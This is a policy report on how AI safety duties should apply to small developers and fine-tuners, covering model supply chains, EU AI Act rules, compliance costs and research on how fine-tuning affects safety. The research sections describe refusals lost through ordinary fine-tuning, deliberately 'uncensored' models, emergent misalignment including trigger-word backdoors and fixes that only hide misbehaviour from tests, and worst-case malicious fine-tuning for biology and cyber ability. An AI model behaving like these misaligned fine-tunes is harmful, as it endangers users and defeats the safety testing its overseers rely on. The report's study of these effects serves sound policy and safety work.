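# Scaling AI safety obligations to small developers and fine-tuners

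## Small developers, fine-tuners and the duties in question

Laws on the safety of AI models require developers to test their models before release, document them and report serious accidents, among other things. Legislators wrote most of these laws with a few large laboratories in mind. But small companies, university groups and individuals also train models, and many more modify models that others have published. Policymakers therefore have to decide which duties should apply to small developers and fine-tuners, and in what form.

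One example is a ten-person company that sells software to farm suppliers. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download, run and modify. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset to change what it does. The company uses several years of customers' questions about pesticides and fertilisers, along with its own answers. Finally, it publishes the fine-tuned model on a website where anyone can download it.

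The company started from a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task because its maker trained it on broad data. (US laws use the term "foundation model".) This is the company's base model, and its maker is the upstream developer. The company is a fine-tuner, or "downstream modifier" in EU guidance. The website is a host. A chain of farm shops that builds the new model into an advice service is a deployer, and the farmer who types in a question is a user. One organisation can hold several of these positions. For example, OpenAI develops the GPT models and also runs a store through which other people distribute customised versions (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

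Real chains are often longer than this. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced 146 descendants of one IBM language model over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations (copies that store the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware) came directly from IBM's model. The other 128 models all descend from two of those fine-tunes, so most of the people in this family downloaded their starting model from another fine-tuner. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, estimate that 7% of all model downloads go to models that have been modified at least twice.

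### Four kinds of developer

"Small developer" can mean several different kinds of actor. A start-up that trains its own speech-recognition model from scratch has few staff but complete knowledge of its model, because it chose the data and could test the model at every stage. A commercial fine-tuner like the farm-software company has paying customers and a registered address, but it knows only what the upstream developer has disclosed about the base model. Commercial fine-tuners are not always small. Williams and colleagues include both start-ups and multinationals among those who modify other developers' models, and they cite a Microsoft service for doing so that grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

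An individual or academic who publishes a modified model without pay has no revenue to cover compliance costs, and a regulator may know only their account name. Yet their models can reach a great many people. According to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest site for hosting models, models from independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. In late October 2026, the trending models on Hugging Face's *Models* page included a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The account that published it had no company name attached, and the title included the word "Uncensored", which usually means that the publisher has removed the base model's tendency to refuse certain requests. The page showed 1.73 million downloads for the modified version and 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

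At the other end, a well-funded laboratory may have raised billions from investors and be training very large models while selling almost nothing. New companies can also work at large scale. Thinking Machines Lab, which started in 2025, had released an open model with 952 billion parameters by the end of July 2026, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In US laws and bills, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which must also pass a revenue or spending test. A laboratory without sales can exceed the computation threshold without passing the revenue or spending test.

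Who is exempt therefore depends heavily on the criterion the law uses. An exemption based on headcount covers the farm-software company and the individual, whatever they publish. One based on revenue may also cover the well-funded laboratory. An exemption for non-commercial work probably covers the publisher of the uncensored model but not the farm-software company, although the publisher has far more users.

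### How many models there are

Laufer and colleagues studied all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face when they collected their data in 2025. By late October 2026 the site's own counter showed 3,192,960. The total rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, 华尔街见闻 reported, which works out at about 2,500 new models a day. Hugging Face's autumn report attributes about one in seven new repositories in September 2026 (datasets and applications as well as models) to software that identified itself as an AI agent, according to a summary by the news site 凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

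It is harder to establish how many of the models are modifications of others. For Alibaba's Qwen family alone, the published figures for 2026 differ by a factor of nearly three:

| Source of the count | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Qwen family | March | over 113,000 |
| Hugging Face, every model tagged "Qwen" | March | over 200,000 |
| Hugging Face's summer report | August | 151,448 |
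| Alibaba | August | over 300,000 |
| Hugging Face's autumn report | end of November | over 170,000 |

The exact August figure comes from Constellation Research, which quotes the summer report at length. The same passage gives 82,506 derivatives for Google's models and a rate of 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own, much higher number. The figures differ partly because of growth over the year, but probably mostly because each party counts different things, since a model may name Qwen as its parent, only carry the tag, or be hosted on another site. A regulator that wanted a register of fine-tuned models would face the same difficulty, because the record of which models derive from which depends heavily on what uploaders declare.

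According to the summer report, 85.6% of these models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories, some 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. (In March Hugging Face had put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half, so the method may have changed.) A duty that applied to every published model would thus fall mainly on models that almost nobody downloads. Downloads are an imperfect guide to danger, though, since an attacker needs only one copy of a model.

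### What a law can require

Six duties recur in AI safety laws and proposals. The right-hand column shows what each might mean for the farm-software company.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Check before release whether the model can help someone cause serious harm, and whether it refuses when it should | Put the same few hundred dangerous chemistry requests to the base model and to the new version, and compare the answers (before-and-after testing) |
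| Documentation | Keep a technical record for regulators and for firms that build on the model | Write down the base model, the added data, the training method and the known faults |
| Published risk framework | Set out in advance which risks the developer watches for and how it will respond | Publish a policy of withholding any version that gives usable instructions for explosives |
| Transparency report | Publish an account of a model's abilities, intended uses, limits and risk tests | Post a few pages beside the download link, with a warning that the model does not know local pesticide rules |
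| Incident reporting | Notify an authority of serious harm or a near miss | Report that a farmer fell ill after mixing two products on the model's advice |
| Outside audit | Let an independent reviewer check whether the developer does what it has promised | Give the reviewer the test logs and the reasons for each release |

Not all of these duties shrink with the size of the developer. A risk framework takes roughly the same effort to write whether the model has ten users or a million, and auditors charge a minimum fee. Incident reporting takes no work until there is an incident, although the company needs some way of hearing about one. Williams and colleagues' examples of what the law might require of fine-tuners are testing the modified model for new dangerous capabilities and reporting risks and incidents.

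Documentation is the one duty on the list that many fine-tuners already perform voluntarily, at least in form. Hugging Face gives each model a page for a "model card", a description of its uses, performance and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that nearly every model with a known parent or child has one. But the child's card is on average about half as long as the parent's, and around 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. A short card may be adequate if it refers readers to the parent's card for whatever has not changed, but text generated by a software library is unlikely to record a safety test.

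### The two parts of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the most comprehensive of the current laws, contains two separate sets of rules. One applies to AI systems based on how they are used. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts these systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Most other systems have light duties or none. The other set of rules applies to general-purpose models, whatever people later do with them. Their providers must, with some exceptions, supply information and documentation to certain users of the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them and protect them against theft and intrusion. The farm-software company's advice tool does not resemble any of the high-risk uses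 on the Commission's list. If a recruitment agency turned the same model into a tool for sorting CVs, that product would be high-risk. Whether the farm-software company has also become the provider of a new general-purpose model depends on how much it changed the old one.

### How a duty can miss its target

A duty fails most simply when it costs more than the developer can pay. A company of ten people has no compliance department, and if the law demands an annual audit, it may stop publishing its models or keep publishing without the audit and hope to go unnoticed. Both outcomes do harm. Fine-tuners adapt models to fields that upstream developers lack the time or knowledge to serve, and as Williams and colleagues point out, some of them find and repair safety faults.

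Developers can also avoid a duty. Licences give a rough indication of how readily they do so, since many upstream developers attach conditions to their models and rely on fine-tuners to pass them on. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found that 15% had changed, mostly from stricter terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence of a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. Some of these changes may breach the original licence. The researchers infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of enforcement. The comparison with statutory duties is loose because a statute has penalties that a licence lacks, but a regulator would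 be dealing with the same developers.

Finally, a duty can leave out the person who creates the risk. If the law binds only the upstream developer, a fine-tuner may still undo, on purpose or by accident, the training that makes a model refuse requests about chemical weapons. Moving the duty to the fine-tuner does not settle the matter. Williams and colleagues argue that the fine-tuner may lack the information about the base model that it needs to recognise a new danger, while the upstream developer cannot foresee every modification. They also concede that verifiable cases of real harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, and suggest that this may be because harms are hard to trace to a particular modification. The scarcity is fair evidence for exempting small actors, but it is weaker than it looks, because the model behind a deepfake or a fraud is seldom identified.

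### Chemicals, data protection and medical devices

AI safety laws are too recent to show how small developers fare under them over a decade or two, but three older regimes have records that long. Each scales its duties differently. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, bases duties on the tonnage a firm makes or imports in a year. EU data protection law relieves organisations with fewer than 250 employees of some record-keeping, unless their handling of personal data is risky. Medical device law bases duties on how dangerous the product is, and in the United States small firms pay reduced fees. Some firms in these fields resemble fine-tuners. A paint maker mixes substances bought from a chemical manufacturer, and a workshop may rebuild another firm's device so thoroughly that it becomes responsible for the result.

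AI models differ most from chemicals and devices in how easily they can be copied. Making twice as much solvent takes roughly twice the material, so tonnage reflects both the size of the business and the amount that could reach people. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and one person with a laptop can supply millions of downloads. Data protection is a closer comparison in this respect, because leaked personal data also spread freely. But its duties mostly apply to organisations that continue to hold and use the data, whereas someone who uploads a model may have no further involvement with it.

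The other difficulty is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. A device manufacturer can call back a faulty pump, a chemical supplier can at least halt deliveries, and an upstream developer can switch off a fine-tuned model that runs only on its own servers. The host of an open-weight model can delete the page, but the copies remain on their owners' machines, along with any models those owners have made from them. Testing before publication therefore matters more for these models than for a pump, and an incident report mainly serves to warn the people who already have a copy.

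## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Whether duties on fine-tuners are worth the burden depends on what fine-tuning can do to a model. Upstream developers usually wait until a model has most of its knowledge before training it to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can weaken those refusals, even if the fine-tuner doesn't intend it. Fine-tuning may also make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to the new training data, or make it more skilled in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. Researchers have studied the loss of refusals most, but they still disagree about how common it is.

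### Refusals lost by accident

The concern dates from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on everyday instructions and found that both gave more harmful answers afterwards. Later work has shown that very little data can be enough to cause this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They tested each model on a standard set of harmful requests before and after training, and used another model to judge whether the replies were unsafe.

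They also compared two training methods. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which is cheaper, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, typically less than 1% of the model's size. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Base model | Method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
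| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Checking the data for harmful content would not have prevented the unsafe answers, because the data contained none. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with its safety training, the Llama model still gave unsafe answers more than 50% of the time. Extra safety training beforehand reduced unsafe answers to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised them to between 60% and 86%, depending on the model and the amount of extra safety training.

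The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate how unsafe a model released by a competent company would be. The same training cut the Llama model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, which is close to guessing on four-option questions. Such a company would notice the drop and start again. The LoRA result at 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the model still scored 65% on MMLU while giving unsafe answers to almost half of the harmful requests.

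*SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant that is closer to what a small firm might build. The assistant was a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions barely changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after), but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal substances. A developer who tested only medical performance would have missed these safety problems.

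Published medical models show the same tendency, with exceptions. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two fine-tuned models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger, so starting from a larger model did not prevent the decline. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety fell in three other medical model families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, but consistently improved in a fourth, UltraMedical.

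### Fine-tunes that stayed safe

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argue that earlier researchers chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily. A real developer would train until the model did its job well, so they did the same. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, using LoRA, and then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions.

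Safety generally worsened in the first pass or two through the data and then recovered. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they were at the start. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which started out fairly unsafe, had improved. Only the smallest model got worse on average. If this holds more widely, a fine-tuner who stops early may publish a less safe model than one who trains longer.

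Other results are hard to reconcile with this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same problems, its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

Some of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured. The Canadian team's maths-trained Llama model gave harmful answers much less often than its base model on one set of safety questions, but more often on another. Some judges look for refusals and others for harmful content, although a model can give a safe answer without refusing. Some models that had learned to answer quiz questions with a single letter also answered dangerous questions that way, and the automated judge marked many of those letters as unsafe.

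Chance also affects how safe a fine-tuned model is. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, an earlier study from the same council, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained each model five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other random choices. In the case with the largest difference, one version complied with 73% of the unsafe requests and another with 82%. Still, fine-tuning made the model less safe for every combination of model and public dataset they tried, by more than chance would explain.

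They then had a model write its own answers to the training questions and fine-tuned it on those. Safety fell far less, which suggests that unfamiliar content does more damage than training itself. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) adds that refusals last longer when the new data do not resemble the upstream developer's safety-training examples. Fine-tuners can rarely check this because upstream developers seldom publish those examples.

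Together, the studies show that ordinary fine-tuning often makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Nobody can yet predict the size of this effect from a description of the model and the data, which is a reason to test the finished model.

### Cheap repairs

Lost refusals are often easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues needed only ten examples of refusals to bring unsafe answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, they needed 50. They think this works because the model still detects harmful requests and the fine-tuning has only changed how it responds to them. Copying the internal state of the original model's last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 97% of the original tendency to refuse.

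Other repairs adjust the parameters directly, without new training. For the clinical assistant, one such method took 2.9 seconds and raised refusals from 57.5% to 72.0%. But when the developers applied the same kind of repair at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. A repaired model therefore needs testing again. Repairs can also reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tried SafeLoRA on a Llama model they had trained to answer science questions. The safest version lost six percentage points of accuracy, while harmful answers fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%. But the same method made both Qwen models safer on maths problems and, at its best settings, more accurate.

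Easy repairs to a model's safeguards only help fine-tuners who want a safe model, and some remove the safeguards on purpose. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with safeguards deliberately removed that were published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

### Misbehaviour outside the training subject

In 2025 researchers reported a stranger effect, in which a model trained to do one narrow task badly starts to behave badly in general. They named it emergent misalignment. The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model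 gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion to have a husband killed, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers infer that the examples' implied intent matters more than the code itself.

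The most awkward finding for a regulator is that these models typically still refused openly harmful requests. A fine-tuner who ran only a refusal test before and after fine-tuning could conclude that such a model was safe. The team also produced models that misbehaved only when the question contained a particular word.

A farm-software company is unlikely to train a model on flawed code, but its archive of customer advice may contain wrong answers, which can have the same effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, several consisting of incorrect advice on cars, careers, money, law or medicine. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data.

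Their score shows how much of the remaining room for deterioration the fine-tuning used up. If a model behaved deceptively in 50% of cases before and 75% after, the score for deception is 0.5. Zero means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the models differed enormously:

| Base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
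| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

For twelve of the datasets, the team also trained on the same questions with good answers, and the scores stayed near zero. A company whose advice is sound therefore faces little risk from this effect. The experiments were also harsher than most real cases, because the researchers picked the most blatantly wrong version of each dataset, while a company's archive would contain mostly correct answers with occasional mistakes.

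The highest and lowest results in the table call for caution. The Ministral model also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so part of its score may reflect reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may mean that the model is robust, or only that LoRA changes less of it, because the model's unusual design leaves part of the network out of LoRA's reach. The team trained each combination only once, so repeated runs could change the ranking. But model size clearly did not determine the results, and a fine-tuner could not have predicted the ranking from the models' names.

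Short tests missed some of the damage. Most earlier studies rely on a handful of standard questions. The models trained on flawed code scored zero on the original eight questions, but the longer test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

This kind of damage may also be harder to repair afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links the broad misbehaviour to a small group of internal features already present in the base model. Suppressing these features throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but editing the parameters after training did not remove the tendency. Domingues and colleagues also point to work showing that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes the usual tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. If so, a fine-tuner would have to prevent the damage during training, which takes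 more skill than adding a few refusals at the end.

### Added ability in dangerous fields

Several AI safety laws are aimed mainly at models that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Fine-tuners have a good argument for exemption from these laws, because a small fine-tune seldom adds much ability that the base model lacked, so the upstream developer's tests should already have found any danger. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which holds that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and instead adds a thin wrapper that changes which abilities the model displays.

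Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its biology scores rose substantially. On OpenAI's own biology tests, however, it beat the company's closed model o3 only once, by a single point, and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two were about level. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, and it reached the same verdict on the fine-tuned gpt-oss (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). These findings call for some caution because OpenAI was deciding whether to release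 its own product. Still, few fine-tuners could match its budget or its training methods.

Small fine-tunes can greatly improve scores on ordinary tests, but the gains are easy to misread. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,201 school science questions, and its accuracy rose from 19% to 69%. Most of those questions have four options, so the original model did worse than random guessing. It probably failed to answer in the required form, and fine-tuning taught it to give a letter. Much of the gain would then be the kind of wrapper that Jain and colleagues describe. The maths results from Vishnubhotla's team are harder to dismiss. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46% to 68% after training on about 7,500 problems.

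The best evidence against the fine-tuners' argument is a 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues, summarised by Williams and colleagues, which estimated how much extra training compute would match the gains from techniques for improving a finished model. Most of the techniques matched the gain from more than five times the original training compute, and many matched the gain from more than twenty times, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the review also covered tools, prompting and other techniques that leave the parameters unchanged, and it measured gains by benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of whether a model could help with a weapon.

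The argument is also incomplete because it covers only the knowledge a model contains, and a base model may already contain dangerous knowledge that only its refusals keep from users. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. OpenAI attributes part of the overall improvement to the end of refusals and part to new ability. A fine-tuner who adds no knowledge can still make existing knowledge available, and may do so by accident.

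The open-weight models available for fine-tuning are also becoming more capable. By late 2025 they trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A gain from fine-tuning that left gpt-oss below OpenAI's threshold could push a stronger base model over it.

### Size of the change and size of the effect

Small modifications can have large effects on a model's refusals, so the experiments give little support for exempting fine-tuners who use little data or computing power. The EU's guidance takes roughly this approach, with a threshold of one third of the base model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Guo and colleagues undid most of the model's refusals with full fine-tuning, using five passes over 100 examples. Even if each example ran to 1,000 tokens, that comes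 to half a million tokens, or one part in 30 million of what Meta used.

The harm also doesn't grow steadily with the amount of training. In full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples did slightly less damage to refusals than 100, and the Canadian team saw safety recover as training went on. Ten well-chosen examples repaired the damage. The share of parameters a fine-tuner changes is a somewhat better guide, since LoRA did much less harm than full fine-tuning at both sizes. But a test based on that share would still have cleared the Llama model that answered 45% of harmful requests.

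A limit based on compute is easier to defend when the concern is new dangerous abilities. OpenAI used expert staff and a large budget to try to add such abilities to a model and still fell short of its "High" level, so an ordinary company adapting a model to its own customers is unlikely to get further by accident. Exempting small modifications is therefore fairly safe if the aim is to catch fine-tuners who create new abilities. But the exemption would not ensure that a model still refuses what its base model refused. It would cover cases like the clinical assistant, whose developers could find the fault only by testing for it.

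## What compliance costs a small firm and what lighter rules save

Testing whether the clinical assistant had stopped refusing requests it should refuse would have cost about the same for a start-up as for a multinational. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is similarly independent of firm size, so it takes up the largest share of revenue at the firms that earn the least.

Suppose a firm with annual revenue R pays a fixed cost F to comply, plus v per euro of revenue, for instance to handle more customers' complaints. Its total cost is F + vR, or F/R + v as a share of revenue. If F is €300,000, the fixed part is 30% of revenue for a firm that sells €1 million a year and 0.06% for one that sells €500 million. If v adds another 1% for both, the totals are 31% and 1.06%.

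Lowering the variable cost v helps every firm in proportion to its size, but only cutting the fixed cost F narrows the gap between small and large firms. Some fixed costs also apply to each model rather than each firm, so an independent developer who publishes twenty fine-tuned models a year could face a larger bill than a laboratory that publishes two.

### Cost estimates for the AI Act

Most compliance cost figures in the European debate trace back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022), which estimated the cost of the duties that the European Commission was planning for high-risk uses of AI. The team came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They did most of the work in late 2020, before the Commission published its proposal.

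The most expensive item was the quality management system, which the Act requires from every provider of a high-risk system. It consists of the written procedures, assigned responsibilities and records that a company uses to check its own work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus upkeep. The Commission's estimates were far lower. A cost table in the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a file from the Commission's internal reviewers, lists a few thousand euros for each AI application.

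| Cost | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000–330,000, once | CEPS |
| Maintaining it | €71,400 a year | CEPS |
| Meeting the technical requirements | €6,000–7,000 once and €5,000–8,000 recurring, per application | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per application | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
| Audit of the quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |

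A firm with €1 million in revenue that turns an open-weight model into a high-risk tool for sorting CVs pays €9,000 to €14,500 upfront, or about 1% of a year's revenue, excluding the quality management system. If it has to build that system from nothing, setting it up alone costs 19% to 33% of a year's revenue, and maintaining it costs another 7% every year.

The Commission left the larger figure out of its assessment. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff argued that counting the cost of quality management would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had it in place. They told Tech Monitor that a company starting from scratch would be a "truly exceptional case", because most of the firms affected already had to follow product safety law. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a software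 start-up that has never sold a regulated product.

The omission also confused the public argument. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* (2021) noted that the Commission used the study as its main source but excluded some categories of cost, so the two documents need to be treated separately. Critics often merged them. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which also said that a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system.

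CEPS replied that the total was grossly exaggerated. The Center had apparently applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. In the study, that rate applied only to high-risk systems, which the researchers assumed to be 10% of all systems, and it applied in full only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. Limiting the rate to high-risk systems would by itself reduce the €31 billion to about €3 billion.

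The reply is less convincing on the €400,000. CEPS thought the Center had simply added one year's maintenance to the upper estimate for setting up the system, but maintenance recurs every year. Even on the lowest estimate, a company that starts from nothing will have spent €407,000 after three years of maintenance, and over five years the maintenance costs more than the set-up. So €400,000 is too high for the first year, but a company that stays in business will end up spending more than that.

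Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, criticised the researchers for valuing staff time at a single hourly wage for IT workers, although AI developers and compliance specialists cost far more. Voss calculated that a one-off cost of €400,000 would equal 40% of the annual profit of a firm with €10 million in turnover and a 10% margin, and four years' profit for a firm with €1 million in turnover and the same margin.

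Nobody in this exchange measured how the compliance burden varies with firm size. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* noted that the EU study calculated only total costs, which leaves out any disproportionate effect on SMEs. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act* modelled a single firm and warned that high costs could cripple smaller companies. But the severe cases are among firms smaller than its example, which had revenue of €23.2 million. Even the upper set-up estimate is only 1.4% of that revenue.

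The European Commission concluded in its SME test that the Act would leave most SMEs unaffected, because the expensive duties cover only high-risk uses. The study's estimates are of little use for firms that train or modify general-purpose models, because they exclude the cost of the rules for those models, which legislators added later.

### The price of safety tests

The evidence on fine-tuning supports testing more strongly than any other duty, and the cost of testing depends mainly on the kind of test. Evaluators rarely publish their prices, so the figures below are mostly calculations, with the assumptions stated.

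Running an automated refusal test costs much less than the engineer's time. The Canadian team that fine-tuned four small models used 1,840 unsafe questions. Putting all of them to a base model and its modified version gives 3,680 answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long and a second model reads 1,000 tokens to judge it, the test uses about 5.5 million tokens, which would cost about $55 at an assumed $10 per million. Three days of an engineer's time to prepare the test and read the doubtful answers would cost €3,000 to €6,000 at the day rates in the Commission's table for auditors.

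Agent tests, in which the model carries out a task over many steps, use more computation. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price, testing two models on 200 tasks, five times per task, would cost about $3,700. Realistic hacking exercises take longer than most of those tasks, so a cyber test would probably cost more.

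Expert-led tests cost much more. If five biologists spent four weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model and judging its answers, their 100 working days would cost €100,000 to €200,000 at the same auditors' rates. People with experience of dangerous pathogens may well charge more. Costs can rise much further, as in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which had a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

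| Test | Rough cost | Share of €1 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Automated refusal test, before and after | €3,000–6,000, nearly all staff time | 0.3–0.6% |
| Agent test, 2,000 attempts | About $3,700, plus staff time | About 0.4%, plus staff time |
| Five experts for four weeks | €100,000–200,000 | 10–20% |

A general duty to "test for serious risks" could mean any of these tests. For a small fine-tuner, which test is required matters more than any discount on it. The cheap test is also the one that finds the most common fault, the accidental loss of refusals, but it would miss the broader misbehaviour that some fine-tuned models show.

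### Costs by firm size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), which has the best American data, estimates that an average of 1.34% of the wage bill went on complying with government rules between 2002 and 2014. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell, whereas fixed costs alone would make it highest at the smallest firms. The estimates combine records of which occupations each workplace employed with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation.

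One explanation is that exemptions keep costs down for the smallest employers. Many American rules don't apply to them, while a workplace of 500 has to follow nearly all the rules without a large corporation's economies of scale. Small firms may also ignore rules that nobody enforces against them. And the method counts employees' time, so it may understate compliance costs for a ten-person company that pays an outside lawyer.

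The study covers all regulation, not just AI rules, but it is relevant to where an exemption should end. Relief for the smallest firms doesn't help those that have just outgrown it, and losing that relief suddenly may be why compliance costs are so high for mid-sized firms. Increasing duties gradually would spread the rise in costs over a wider range of firm sizes.

European legislators have acted on similar reasoning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 and extended several reliefs to small mid-caps. These companies have outgrown SME status but employ fewer than 750 people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they must also have either no more than €150 million in turnover or no more than €129 million in assets. Since SMEs have fewer than 250 employees, the American peak falls in the middle of the new category.

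### Reliefs in the AI Act

Some of the reliefs were in the original Act and others are new. They do not all apply to the same firms, and law firms' summaries sometimes leave these differences unclear.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management scaled to size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of some quality management elements | Yes, unless tied to other enterprises | No |
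| Reduced fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower of two penalty caps | Yes | Yes, except for banned practices |
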